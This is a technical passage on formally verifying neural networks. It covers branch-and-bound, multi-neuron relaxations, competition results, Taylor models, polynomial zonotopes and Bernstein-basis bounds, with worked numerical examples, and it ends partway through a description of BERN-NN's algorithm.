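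The procedure is complete for ReLU networks because $v$ undecided neurons have at most $2^v$ sign patterns, so the splitting must end. Once all signs are fixed, minimising the margin is a linear program, and by duality the best $\beta$ values give its exact minimum. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If no input satisfies the sign conditions, the bound can rise without limit and the verifier drops the subproblem. Gradient ascent only approaches the best $\beta$ values, so a strict guarantee also needs an exact linear programming solver for the remaining subproblems.

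The exponential worst case also affects the written proofs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the size of the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces depends heavily on the number of splits. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network ever outputs a positive number is NP-hard even with a single input, if the depth is unrestricted.

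### Fewer and better splits

Much of the recent work therefore tries to keep the search tree small, for example by estimating what several candidate splits would achieve before choosing one. Davis et al. (2026) show that FSB, a leading rule for choosing splits, is a special case of such lookahead. They added lookahead to Marabou and to α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines the methods above, and report consistent speedups in both.

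Another way is to shrink the region that is still unverified. A linear bound that fails over the whole box may succeed on most of it, and the verifier can discard that part. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, adds this technique, called domain clipping, to α,β-CROWN. In the example, the first bound on $2.25 - s$ was $0.25 - x_1$, which is already positive for $x_1 < 0.25$. Restricting $x_1$ to $[0.25, 1]$ narrows both neurons' ranges to $[-0.75, 2]$, and new upper lines leave only $x_1 \ge 0.797$ unverified. A third bound, computed on that strip, is about 0.07, so two clips and three linear bounds complete the proof without any splits. On a harder task, proving that neural controllers are stable, the α,β-CROWN team claims in the competition report that clipping can reduce the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

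Some tools also split the input box. PyRAT, for example, does this on smaller networks and splits ReLU neurons on larger ones. Cutting the box along its coordinates is practical with five inputs, but when the input is an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

All the bounds so far treat each neuron separately, which limits their precision even with better slopes. The triangle is the smallest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, so a convex relaxation that handles neurons one at a time can be no tighter than one that imposes every triangle at once. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019, and Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, accept it as inherent to single-neuron bounds.

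The running example has this limitation. At $x = (1, 0)$, both neurons receive 1, and the triangle on $[-2,2]$ allows each to output up to 1.5. So $s = 3$ satisfies every constraint, although the true value at that input is 2. No method that uses only these triangles can therefore prove an upper bound below 3.

The quadratic $(h+2)^2/8$ also treats one neuron at a time, but it lowered the bound to 2.5 because the region under an upward-bending curve isn't convex. At $h = 1$ the curve allows an output of 1.125, while the linear bound allows 1.5. So the barrier doesn't apply to polynomial bounds in general, but with those bounds the verifier has to minimise a polynomial over the box, while CROWN minimises only a linear function.

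### Constraints on several neurons

Linear bounds can also get past the barrier if they bound several neurons jointly. In the example, each upper line amounts to $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - 0.5h \le 1$, and adding the two bounds the sum of the left-hand sides by 2. That sum is in fact at most 1, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - 0.5h$ equals $|h|/2$ and $|h_1| + |h_2|$ never exceeds 2 on this box. This joint constraint gives $s \le 1 + x_1 \le 2$, which is exact.

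The difficulty is the number of such constraints. Shmuel and Katz give each neuron in a group a weight of −1, 0 or 1, with at least two weights nonzero. A group of $d$ neurons therefore has $3^d - 2d - 1$ combinations, or 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Each combination requires its own optimization. Earlier methods computed joint constraints for all neurons, which requires a lot of computation on large networks.

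The partial multi-neuron method picks only two or three neurons, all from one layer. It scores neurons with a modified version of a rule for choosing which ones to split, on the reasoning that neurons worth splitting have single-neuron bounds that are too loose. For each joint constraint, it bounds the expression separately for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the loosest result, so the constraint is sound. Linear programs then use these constraints to tighten the bounds in the rest of the network.

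Shmuel and Katz tested this in Marabou on 344 robustness queries, with a limit of 235 minutes each. The networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly bounds and 301 with the partial method. The exhaustive version, which puts joint constraints on nearly all neurons, solved only 94, mostly because it took too long. But on one network with multiplications and a softmax, the exhaustive version solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for DeepPoly.

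Most of the gain comes from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons, which accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. The average time per solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds, but each version's average covers only the queries it solved, so the two averages don't compare speed on the same problems. On dozens of easy queries, the extra constraints only slowed Marabou down. The method takes too much computation to repeat after every split, so Shmuel and Katz apply it once at the start. They ran it without a GPU and leave a comparison with β-CROWN to future work.

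α,β-CROWN obtains joint constraints in the form of cutting planes, linear inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. One of its components, GCP-CROWN, takes them from the solvers used for mixed integer programs, which are linear programs with some whole-number variables. Another, BICCOS, derives them from splits already made. Suppose the verifier has proved the property whenever neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive. With $z_j = 1$ for an active neuron and $z_j = 0$ for an inactive one, the inequality $z_1 \le z_2$ then removes exactly that case from the rest of the search.

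### Smooth activation functions and products

Fixing the signs of neuron inputs doesn't make a sigmoid or tanh network linear. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles general nonlinear functions, still splits a neuron's input range and computes new linear bounds on each part. For tanh on $[-2,2]$, splitting at zero reduces the gap between the best parallel lines from 0.40 to 0.28 on each half, and splitting into four equal parts reduces it to at most 0.08. Once the parts are short, each further halving divides the gap by about four. If the true margin is strictly positive, enough splitting will prove it, but the number of subproblems multiplies with each neuron that must be split.

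Recurrent networks also multiply two activations, as in $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Lin and colleagues enclose this surface between two planes, which they choose together by minimising a weighted sum of the enclosed solid's height and the tilt of the planes. To tighten the planes, they divide the base rectangle into up to 16 parts. They then blend the resulting planes into one, with weights tuned by gradient descent, so splitting doesn't add subproblems.

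### The 2025 competition

The verification competition VNN-COMP runs tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon; the results here are from the sixth, in July 2025. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 16 regular benchmarks received 100.

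| Place | Tool | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting on a GPU | 1566.9 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Logic solving combined with bounds on the network | 1430.2 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes and splitting | 1228.4 |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes and splitting on a GPU | 987.2 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets, which have flat sides | 796.4 |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling, without a sound proof | 593.3 |

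α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances, 1,493 of them with a proof, and had no answer marked wrong. Under an alternative rule that tolerated tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, it scored 1600, which means that no tool beat it on any regular benchmark. Zhou and colleagues state that it has won every edition since 2021.

The networks in the regular track had between 100 parameters and 68 million. The largest were image generators with only five inputs, so parameter counts alone overstate the difficulty. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 to 9,408 inputs, are a better guide to the difficulty for images. An extended track included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its instances changed only one pixel. The vision transformers in the extended track had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

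Some of the conditions favoured the winner. Its team proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, and the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds. However, the team had removed the CIFAR-100 instances that plain CROWN could verify, and its lead also extended to benchmarks from other groups.

None of the seven teams mentions polynomial bounds of degree two or higher when describing its tool. The ranking therefore shows how well linear bounds and splitting now perform on large networks, but it includes no direct test of a polynomial method.

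## Carrying sets through a network as polynomials

CROWN works backwards from one margin, so its linear bounds apply only to that margin. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes, the two main ways of carrying polynomials through a network, work forwards. They write the value of every neuron in a layer as a polynomial in the network's inputs plus a bounded error, and use these to compute the next layer's polynomials. Because all the neurons in a layer share the same variables, this preserves the dependency between them. Zonotopes also preserve it, using linear expressions. Polynomials can represent curvature as well, but whether that justifies the extra computation depends on what happens to the values afterwards.

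### Two neurons that compute |x|

Let $x \in [-1,1]$ and $u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is just $|x|$. The parallelogram relaxation replaces the two neurons by

$$0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e_1 \quad\text{and}\quad -0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unknown errors in $[-1,1]$. In the sum the terms in $x$ cancel, which leaves $u = 0.5 + 0.25(e_1 + e_2)$. Its range is $[0,1]$, exactly the true range.

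The best uniform quadratic for ReLU on $[-1,1]$ is $x^2/2 + x/2 + 1/16$, with an error of at most 1/16, a quarter of the parallelogram's. Adding the two neurons now gives

$$u = x^2 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16}(e_1 + e_2),$$

whose range is $[0, 1.25]$. So the better fit gives the looser bound. The linear description of $u$ is a flat strip of height 1 whose edges happen to touch the highest and lowest values of $|x|$. The quadratic description is a curved strip only 0.25 high that follows $|x|$ closely but sticks out a little at the top.

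Keeping the polynomial helps when a later step also depends on $x$. Suppose that step computes $x^2 - u(x)$, whose true range is $[-0.25, 0]$. The linear description of $u$ no longer contains $x$, so the tightest range it can give is $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$. With the quadratics, $x^2$ cancels and leaves $-\tfrac18 \pm \tfrac18$, which is exact.

A ReLU network never computes $x^2$ itself. Such terms come from the equations of a physical system that the network controls, or from networks that multiply activations. Splitting at $x = 0$ also solves this example, using two subproblems with linear bounds instead of one calculation with quadratics. For $x \ge 0$ we have $u = x$, and $x^2$ lies between the lines $x - \tfrac14$ and $x$, so the difference $x^2 - u$ lies in $[-0.25, 0]$. The case $x \le 0$ is symmetric.

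### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function $f$ over a box $D$ is a polynomial $p$ together with a remainder interval $I$ such that

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \qquad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict definition, which also requires $p$ to agree with $f$ and its derivatives at the centre of the box. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) drops that condition.

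The definition gives an interval for the output at each input, not just a set that contains all the outputs. Having an interval at each input is what allowed $x^2$ to cancel. Wang and colleagues call this kind of bound a functional over-approximation, as opposed to an enclosure of the range.

Two rules are enough to calculate with Taylor models. Let $B(p)$ be any interval that contains the values of $p$ over the box. The sum of $(p, I)$ and $(q, J)$ is $(p+q,\; I+J)$. Their product is

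$$\bigl(pq - r,\;\; I\cdot B(q) + B(p)\cdot J + I\cdot J + B(r)\bigr),$$

where $r$ collects the terms of $pq$ whose degree exceeds a chosen limit. Without the limit, the polynomials would soon become too long to store. With it, the dropped terms end up in the remainder, where they lose their connection to $x$.

A verifier applies a layer in four steps:

1. It multiplies the vector of Taylor models by the weight matrix and adds the biases, which gives a Taylor model for each neuron's input.
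2. It bounds that input by an interval $[l,u]$.
3. It picks a polynomial for the activation function on $[l,u]$ and computes a remainder.
4. It substitutes the neuron's Taylor model into that polynomial, using the two rules, and adds the new remainder.

### Why remainders grow

Let the next layer contain the neuron $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.5)$. Its input is $z = x^2 - \tfrac38$ with remainder $\pm 0.125$, and ranges over $[-0.5, 0.75]$. The best uniform quadratic there is $\tfrac23 z^2 + \tfrac12 z + \tfrac3{64}$, with an error of about 0.047. Substituting gives

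$$v = \tfrac23 x^4 - \tfrac3{64} \;\pm\; 0.224.$$

The remainder has nearly doubled in one layer. This layer's own error adds only 0.047, and the other 0.177 is the previous remainder after the quadratic has magnified it.

ReLU never magnifies an error, because its slope is at most 1, but the best quadratic can, because its slope reaches 1.5 at the upper end of this range. The parallelogram for the same neuron has slope 0.6, so it shrinks the incoming error to 0.075 and then adds 0.15 of its own, for a total of 0.225. After two layers, the line is therefore as accurate as the quadratic, and the resulting polynomial has degree 2 instead of 4.

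Kochdumper and colleagues found that the closed-form quadratic usually beat the least-squares fit on ReLU networks, and the slope may also help explain why. On a range centred at zero, the slope of the closed-form curve never exceeds 1, while that of the least-squares curve fitted to ten samples reaches about 1.35.

Limiting the degree also loosens the bounds. If the limit had been 2, the term $\tfrac23 x^4$ would have moved into the remainder and widened it by 0.67. Only a constant polynomial would have been left, so the calculation would have amounted to ordinary interval arithmetic with extra computation.

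The third cause appears when later layers recombine errors from several neurons. Suppose two neurons have independent errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in $[-1,1]$. The next layer computes their sum and their difference, and the layer after that adds the two results, with no undecided neurons in between. The true error is $(e_1 + e_2) + (e_1 - e_2) = 2e_1$, which lies in $[-2,2]$. With interval remainders, the verifier records $[-2,2]$ for both the sum and the difference, then adds these intervals to get $[-4,4]$. This is called the wrapping effect because the set of possible error pairs is a tilted square, which the verifier wraps in an upright box at every layer.

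### Verisig 2.0 and POLAR

Verisig 2.0, a tool for sigmoid and tanh networks that Ivanov and colleagues published in 2021, takes two remedies from the older literature on Taylor models. One of them, shrink wrapping, moves the remainder into the polynomial. For instance, $2x \pm 0.1$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$ has the range $[-2.1, 2.1]$, and so does $2.1x'$ with $x'$ in $[-1,1]$ and no remainder. But $x'$ is no longer the input $x$, so the result encloses the range but loses the link between each input and its output.

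Preconditioning writes the Taylor model as two maps, typically a polynomial whose values roughly fill a unit box, followed by a linear change of coordinates. The verifier can choose coordinates that suit the set's shape. If the coordinates are tilted to match a long, slanted error region, a narrow box can enclose it, whereas a box aligned with the original axes would have to be larger.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *POLAR* that these remedies are insufficient, because substituting one Taylor model into another often still causes overestimation. When they ran Verisig 2.0 on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, its remainders had reached $10^{15}$ by the fourth control step. Although this test was run by a competitor, Kochdumper and colleagues also list rapid remainder growth as a weakness of both Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. Le and colleagues, whose team includes an author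 of the original Verisig, still apply shrink wrapping whenever a remainder becomes large.

POLAR, from the group behind ReachNN, changes two steps of the procedure. The first is the choice of polynomial. For each activation function, POLAR computes both a Taylor expansion and a Bernstein polynomial. The Bernstein polynomial also works for ReLU, where Taylor expansion fails. POLAR then substitutes the neuron's input into both and keeps the result with the narrower remainder.

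Comparing the fits before substitution would take less computation, but it can pick the wrong one. Huang and colleagues give an example with two cubic approximations to the sigmoid, whose remainders are 0.00027 and 0.00048 wide. The neuron's input already carries a remainder of ±0.1. After substitution, they report remainders of about ±0.047 for the first cubic and ±0.025 for the second, so the worse fit gives the smaller remainder. The ±0.047 looks like a mistake, since the product rule above gives about ±0.026, but the second cubic's remainder is still slightly smaller. The second cubic has a linear coefficient of 0.24855 instead of 0.25, and when the incoming error is hundreds of times larger than the error of the fit, this small difference in slope matters more than the difference in fit.

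POLAR's second change, the symbolic remainder, deals with the wrapping effect. Let $Q$ be the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients of a layer's activation polynomials, and $W$ its weight matrix. An incoming remainder $I$ contributes $QWI$ to the next layer through the linear terms. POLAR doesn't evaluate this product as an interval. It stores $I$ and the matrix $QW$ separately, and in later layers it multiplies only the matrices. After $i$ layers the first remainder's contribution is

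$$Q_i W_i \cdots Q_1 W_1\, I_1,$$

and POLAR evaluates it once, at the end of the network. In the example with $e_1$ and $e_2$, multiplying the matrices first gives the exact result $[-2,2]$. Only the linear terms benefit, since POLAR still evaluates an interval whenever a remainder enters a square or a higher power. The bookkeeping makes the running time quadratic in the number of layers.

Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the quadrotor, whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The table gives the width of the remainder, in thousandths, for one state variable after 50 control steps. The radius is that of the set of starting states, and a dash means the analysis did not reach step 50.

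| Radius | Degree | Plain Taylor models | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 |

Most of the gain comes from the symbolic remainders, which make the result five to eight times narrower whenever the plain version finishes. Bernstein polynomials matter mainly near the point of failure. POLAR used them for less than a tenth of the 9,600 activation functions in each run, because on narrow ranges the Taylor expansion of a sigmoid is about as accurate and its remainder is easier to bound tightly. A controller with ReLUs would depend on Bernstein polynomials far more. Despite the extra work, the full version was also faster at radius 0.1 and degree 3, taking 287 seconds against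 the plain version's 352, because tighter sets reduce the computation in later steps.

For ReLU, POLAR's successor, POLAR-Express, replaces the sampled bound on the Bernstein error with the exact error at the kink. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds on one small ReLU controller, compared with 7.1 seconds for POLAR.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Symbolic remainders graft a zonotope onto a Taylor model. Polynomial zonotopes build it in from the start. Kochdumper and colleagues define one as the set of all points

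$$c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Bigr) G_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, G_{I,j}, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1].$$

The vector $c$ is a fixed centre, the vectors $G_i$ and $G_{I,j}$ are generators, and the whole numbers $E_{ki}$ are exponents. The $\alpha_k$ are dependent factors, which may occur in several terms and in higher powers. In a network, they represent the inputs. The $\beta_j$ are independent factors, which each occur in only one term and represent the approximation errors. If the exponents form an identity matrix, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

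A two-dimensional example from their paper, written out by coordinates, is the set of points $(y_1, y_2)$ with

$$y_1 = 4 + 2\alpha_1 + (1 + 2\alpha_1^3)\,\alpha_2 + \beta_1, \qquad y_2 = 4 + 2\,(1 + \alpha_1^3)\,\alpha_2 .$$

The term $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ bends the set, so it need not be convex.

A linear layer needs no approximation. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ and adding a bias $b$ turns $c$ into $Wc + b$ and each generator $g$ into $Wg$, and leaves the exponents unchanged. The errors from earlier layers keep their directions, so this step causes no wrapping effect.

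Squaring is where the two kinds of factors part. Take the one-dimensional set $z = \alpha + 0.1\beta$. Multiplying out gives

$$z^2 = \alpha^2 + 0.2\,\alpha\beta + 0.01\,\beta^2 .$$

The first term contains only dependent factors, and the method keeps it unchanged. It replaces the product $\alpha\beta$ with a new independent factor that ranges over $[-1,1]$. Since $\beta^2$ lies in $[0,1]$, the method replaces it with $0.5 + 0.5\beta'$, where $\beta'$ is another new factor. The result is $\alpha^2 + 0.005 \pm 0.205$, so the error lies in $[-0.2, 0.21]$. A Taylor model of the same set would have the remainder $[-0.21, 0.21]$. Kochdumper and colleagues could have computed the square exactly by converting the $\beta$s to dependent factors, but chose the enclosure to save computation.

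The method needs bounds $[l,u]$ on each neuron's input. Exact bounds would take too long to compute for every neuron, so a quicker version bounds each term separately and adds the results. A term with generator $g$ lies between $-|g|$ and $|g|$. But if all its exponents are even, the product of its factors lies in $[0,1]$, so the term lies between 0 and $g$. In the two-dimensional example, this gives $4 \pm 6$, or $[-2, 10]$, for the first coordinate, whose true range is $[0, 10]$. For the second it gives $[0,8]$, which is exact.

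The polynomial keeps the dependency, but the quick enclosure discards it whenever the method computes numerical bounds. For $\alpha^2 - \alpha$, whose true range is $[-0.25, 2]$, the enclosure returns $[-1, 2]$. The bound on $x^2 - u(x)$ was exact only because the two $x^2$ terms cancelled before the enclosure was applied. A loose $[l,u]$ also widens the remainder of the next activation function, which loosens the bounds in later layers.

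The whole algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues treats one layer at a time:

1. Compute the polynomial zonotope of each neuron's input with the exact linear map.
2. Bound it with the quick enclosure, which gives $l$ and $u$.
3. Choose a quadratic for the activation function on $[l,u]$. A ReLU that isn't undecided needs none.
4. Apply the quadratic to the polynomial zonotope.
5. Add the approximation error as a new independent generator for each neuron.
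6. Merge generators with equal exponents, and if too many remain, replace some by a simpler enclosure.

The last step is necessary because each quadratic map roughly squares the number of dependent generators. Using a linear approximation in step 3 avoids that growth. For ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. This is consistent with the result above, where a line and a quadratic did equally well in the second layer.

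They compared the resulting shapes on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and a hidden layer of 50 neurons. In their plots, polynomial zonotopes follow the non-convex set of outputs more closely than zonotopes, star sets or Taylor models do. They attribute the advantage over Taylor models to a remainder that keeps its direction and to the use of least-squares fits instead of Taylor expansions. Both explanations are plausible, but they are not tested there, and the plots cover only three very small networks. The difference at a single neuron is small. For $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.5)$, polynomial zonotopes give an error of ±0.221 around a slightly shifted centre, against ±0.224 for Taylor models. The larger gain must come from layers in which many errors recombine, and POLAR's symbolic remainders recover much of that gain.

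Wang and colleagues object that polynomial zonotopes bound only a function's range because they don't use its variables, but this seems too strict for a single pass through a network. If the input box uses one dependent factor per coordinate, those factors remain through every step, and the enclosure holds for each of their values separately, because only products that contain an independent factor are replaced by new factors. Kochdumper and colleagues rely on this when they combine a controller's outputs with the states that caused them. The objection does apply after a reduction step replaces dependent generators with independent ones.

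### Symbols with names

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) removes the distinction between the two kinds of factors. In a symbolic polynotope, every factor, including each error term, is a symbol identified by its own number. Two expressions that contain symbol 7 therefore refer to the same unknown quantity, wherever they arose.

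The errors can now appear in products and still be tracked individually, which is the exact calculation that Kochdumper and colleagues avoided. This makes the expressions longer, even in a single neuron. In their example, a ReLU receives $0.5 - 0.5s_1 + s_1s_2$, which ranges over $[-1,2]$. The quadratic approximation turns these three terms into seven, with degrees of up to 4. The constant and the terms in $s_1$ and $s_1s_2$ stay, with new coefficients. Terms in $s_1^2$, $s_1^2s_2$ and $s_1^2s_2^2$ are added, as is a new symbol $s_3$ for the approximation error. Trapiello and colleagues prove that the coefficient of $s_3$ is at most three eighths of the parallelogram's error coefficient, provided that neither end of the range is more than twice as far from zero as the other. To keep the expressions short, they cap the degree or merge the least important terms into new symbols.

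They enclosed the outputs of random ReLU networks with two inputs and 100 neurons per layer. On a laptop, this took 0.18 seconds for one hidden layer and 3.3 seconds for four. The input box was only 0.2 wide, so there may not have been many undecided neurons. The plots again show the shapes of the enclosures without a measure of how tight they are. For their control problems, Trapiello and colleagues mostly report results for the linear version, symbolic zonotopes, which already preserves the dependency between the network and the system.

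### Choosing degrees and lowering exponents

Kochdumper and colleagues left open how to decide automatically which layers should use a quadratic. Ladner and Althoff later automated the choice of degree for each neuron. A good rule has to depend on more than the error of each fit, since a neuron with a large error may have little effect on the margin.

The same two researchers also proposed exponent relaxation of polynomial zonotopes, which replaces a high exponent with a lower one and adds an error term to cover the difference. This can shorten the polynomial. For example, $\alpha^3$ differs from $0.75\alpha$ by at most 0.25 on $[-1,1]$, so a term in $\alpha^3$ can merge with an existing term in $\alpha$ once the error term is added. Without the relaxation, a verifier that had to remove the $\alpha^3$ term would replace it with an independent factor, with an error of up to 1.

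### Circuits with uncertain weights

In all the examples so far, the weights were fixed and only the inputs varied. In May 2026, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues applied polynomial zonotopes to analog neural networks, in which the weights themselves are uncertain. Such a network is a physical circuit that computes with electric currents to save power. Small manufacturing variations change the properties of its transistors, which changes all its weights at once. Designers usually check the effect by Monte Carlo methods, simulating the circuit many times with randomly drawn properties.

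The circuit has more than 50 process parameters. A sensitivity analysis showed that two of them, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, account for most of the variation in a neuron's output. For each of the 64 nominal values a weight can take, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues fitted a degree-3 polynomial in $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ to simulations of a single neuron. A third variable covers the influence of the remaining parameters. A layer's weight matrix then becomes a matrix polynomial zonotope, which has matrices in place of the vectors $c$, $G_i$ and $G_{I,j}$. The verifier multiplies this matrix polynomial zonotope by the polynomial zonotope of the layer's inputs.

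This is a natural use of dependent factors because the same $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ occur in every weight of every layer, so the weights vary together in a known way. Interval weights would let each weight vary independently and so include combinations that no manufactured chip could have. The products of weights and activations are also polynomials from the outset, so the nonlinearity is part of the problem itself.

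The table compares the time per test input with that of the circuit simulation. Coverage is the average share of simulated outputs that the computed set contains. CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

| Task | Simulation | Polynomial zonotopes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 5,480 s | 9.50 s | 99.08% |
| Iris | 866 s | 1.15 s | 98.01% |
| MNIST | 29,593 s | 1.77 s | 97.77% |
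| MNIST, CNN | 84,409 s | 3.37 s | 99.51% |

The verifier was about 580 to 25,000 times faster than the simulations, although it ran on a home computer and the simulations ran on a workstation. Fitting the weight polynomials took another 12 minutes, but only had to be done once for all the networks built from this circuit.

A coverage below 100% means that the set doesn't enclose everything the circuit can do. The verifier is sound for the fitted model, in which $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ stay within three standard deviations of their nominal values. Some manufactured circuits will fall outside that range, and regression provides no proven bound on the error of the weight polynomials. The third variable's range also comes from samples. The guarantee therefore rests on statistics, which may be acceptable to a chip designer who would otherwise rely on simulation.

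Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues also counted the test inputs that the verifier could prove correct for every parameter value in the allowed range. On 100 MNIST digits, the fully connected network classified 87% correctly with nominal weights. The verified share was 78% when the parameters could vary by one standard deviation and 59% when they could vary by three. The corresponding figures were 93%, 81% and 28% for the convolutional network, and 98%, 96% and 27% for the Breast Cancer network. They conclude that the physical variations become too large for useful predictions, which is also why they kept the networks small. The verified shares alone can't confirm this, because a loose enclosure would produce the same decline. Counting how often the simulated circuits change their answer would separate the two causes.

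## Bounding a network in Bernstein form

Bounding a polynomial term by term, as the quick enclosure of polynomial zonotopes does, gives $[-1,2]$ for $x^2 - x$ on $[-1,1]$ instead of the true $[-0.25,2]$. BERN-NN, a tool by Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, writes its polynomials in the Bernstein basis, where the coefficients directly give bounds that are easy to tighten. For each neuron it keeps two polynomials, one above the neuron's value everywhere in the input box and one below, so it needs no remainder.

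### The basis and its enclosure property

On an interval $[l,u]$, the Bernstein basis polynomials of degree $n$ are

$$b_k(x) = \binom{n}{k}\, t^k (1-t)^{n-k}, \qquad t = \frac{x-l}{u-l}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, n.$$

Any polynomial $p$ of degree at most $n$ equals $\sum_k c_k\, b_k(x)$ for exactly one choice of numbers $c_k$, its Bernstein coefficients. The enclosure property is that

$$\min_k c_k \;\le\; p(x) \;\le\; \max_k c_k \qquad \text{for every } x \in [l,u].$$

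On $[l,u]$ both $t$ and $1-t$ are nonnegative, so every $b_k(x)$ is nonnegative. By the binomial theorem, the $b_k(x)$ sum to $(t + (1-t))^n = 1$. So $p(x)$ is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

At $x = l$ only $b_0$ is nonzero, so $c_0 = p(l)$, and likewise $c_n = p(u)$. The lower bound is therefore exact if the smallest coefficient is the first or the last, which a program can check.

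Fatnassi and Shoukry (2022), in *PolyARBerNN*, give the conversion formula for any number of variables. With one variable, write $p$ as $\sum_j a_j t^j$. Then

$$c_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{k}{j}}{\binom{n}{j}}\, a_j .$$

Substituting $x = 2t - 1$ turns $x^2 - x$ on $[-1,1]$ into $2 - 6t + 4t^2$ on $[0,1]$. Its Bernstein coefficients are $c_0 = 2$, $c_1 = 2 - \tfrac62 = -1$ and $c_2 = 2 - 6 + 4 = 0$. They give the bounds $[-1,2]$, which at this stage are no better than those from bounding the terms separately.

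These coefficients differ from the sampled values that define the Bernstein approximation of a function such as ReLU. Sampled values do not always bound a polynomial. For example, sampling $x^2 - x$ at −1, 0 and 1 gives 2, 0 and 0, but the polynomial is negative between 0 and 1, outside the interval $[0,2]$. Read literally, the definitions of Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues state the enclosure property for sampled values, which would be unsound.

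### Subdivision

Halving the interval tightens the bounds, and the new coefficients come from the old ones by repeatedly averaging neighbours (de Casteljau's algorithm):

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} 2 & & -1 & & 0 \\ & 0.5 & & -0.5 & \\ & & 0 & & \end{array}$$

The left edge of the triangle, $(2, 0.5, 0)$, holds the coefficients on $[-1,0]$, and the right edge, read upwards as $(0, -0.5, 0)$, holds those on $[0,1]$. This raises the lower bound from −1 to −0.5. Halving $[0,1]$ gives $(0, -0.25, -0.25)$ and $(-0.25, -0.25, 0)$, which raises the lower bound to its exact value, −0.25.

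The second cut happened to fall at 0.5, where the minimum lies, which was a little lucky. For a quadratic with leading coefficient $a$ on an interval of width $w$, the gap is at most $|a|\,w^2/4$, so each halving divides this worst case by four. Subdivision never loosens the bounds, since every new coefficient is an average of old ones. Albool and Shoukry (2026), who work with networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, say in *BernBRS* that subdivision takes on the order of $n^2$ operations.

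Rewriting the same polynomial with a higher $n$ also helps, but much more slowly. At $n = 8$ the lower bound on $x^2 - x$ is still about 0.11 too low.

With several inputs, the basis functions are products of one-variable ones, and the coefficients form a tensor (an array with one axis per input) whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The two-line proof still holds. PolyARBerNN, a solver for systems of polynomial inequalities, uses the coefficient bounds to prune its search. It discards any box on which a polynomial that has to be zero or negative has only positive coefficients. BERN-NN reads its bounds from the coefficients once and doesn't subdivide.

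### BERN-NN, layer by layer

Take the network from the previous section, whose first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x \in [-1,1]$. The second layer computes $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.5)$, where $u$ is the sum of the first two. The user chooses the degree of the ReLU approximation, here 2. BERN-NN then proceeds as follows:

1. Write each network input as a Bernstein polynomial of degree 1. Here $x$ has the coefficients $(-1, 1)$ and serves as its own upper and lower polynomial.
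2. Bound the neuron's input by the smallest coefficient of its lower polynomial and the largest coefficient of its upper one. Both first-layer neurons get $[-1,1]$.
3. Compute the Bernstein approximation of ReLU on that interval, which lies above ReLU, and shift it down to get a lower curve. On $[-1,1]$ these are $(h+1)^2/4$ and $(h+1)^2/4 - \tfrac14$.
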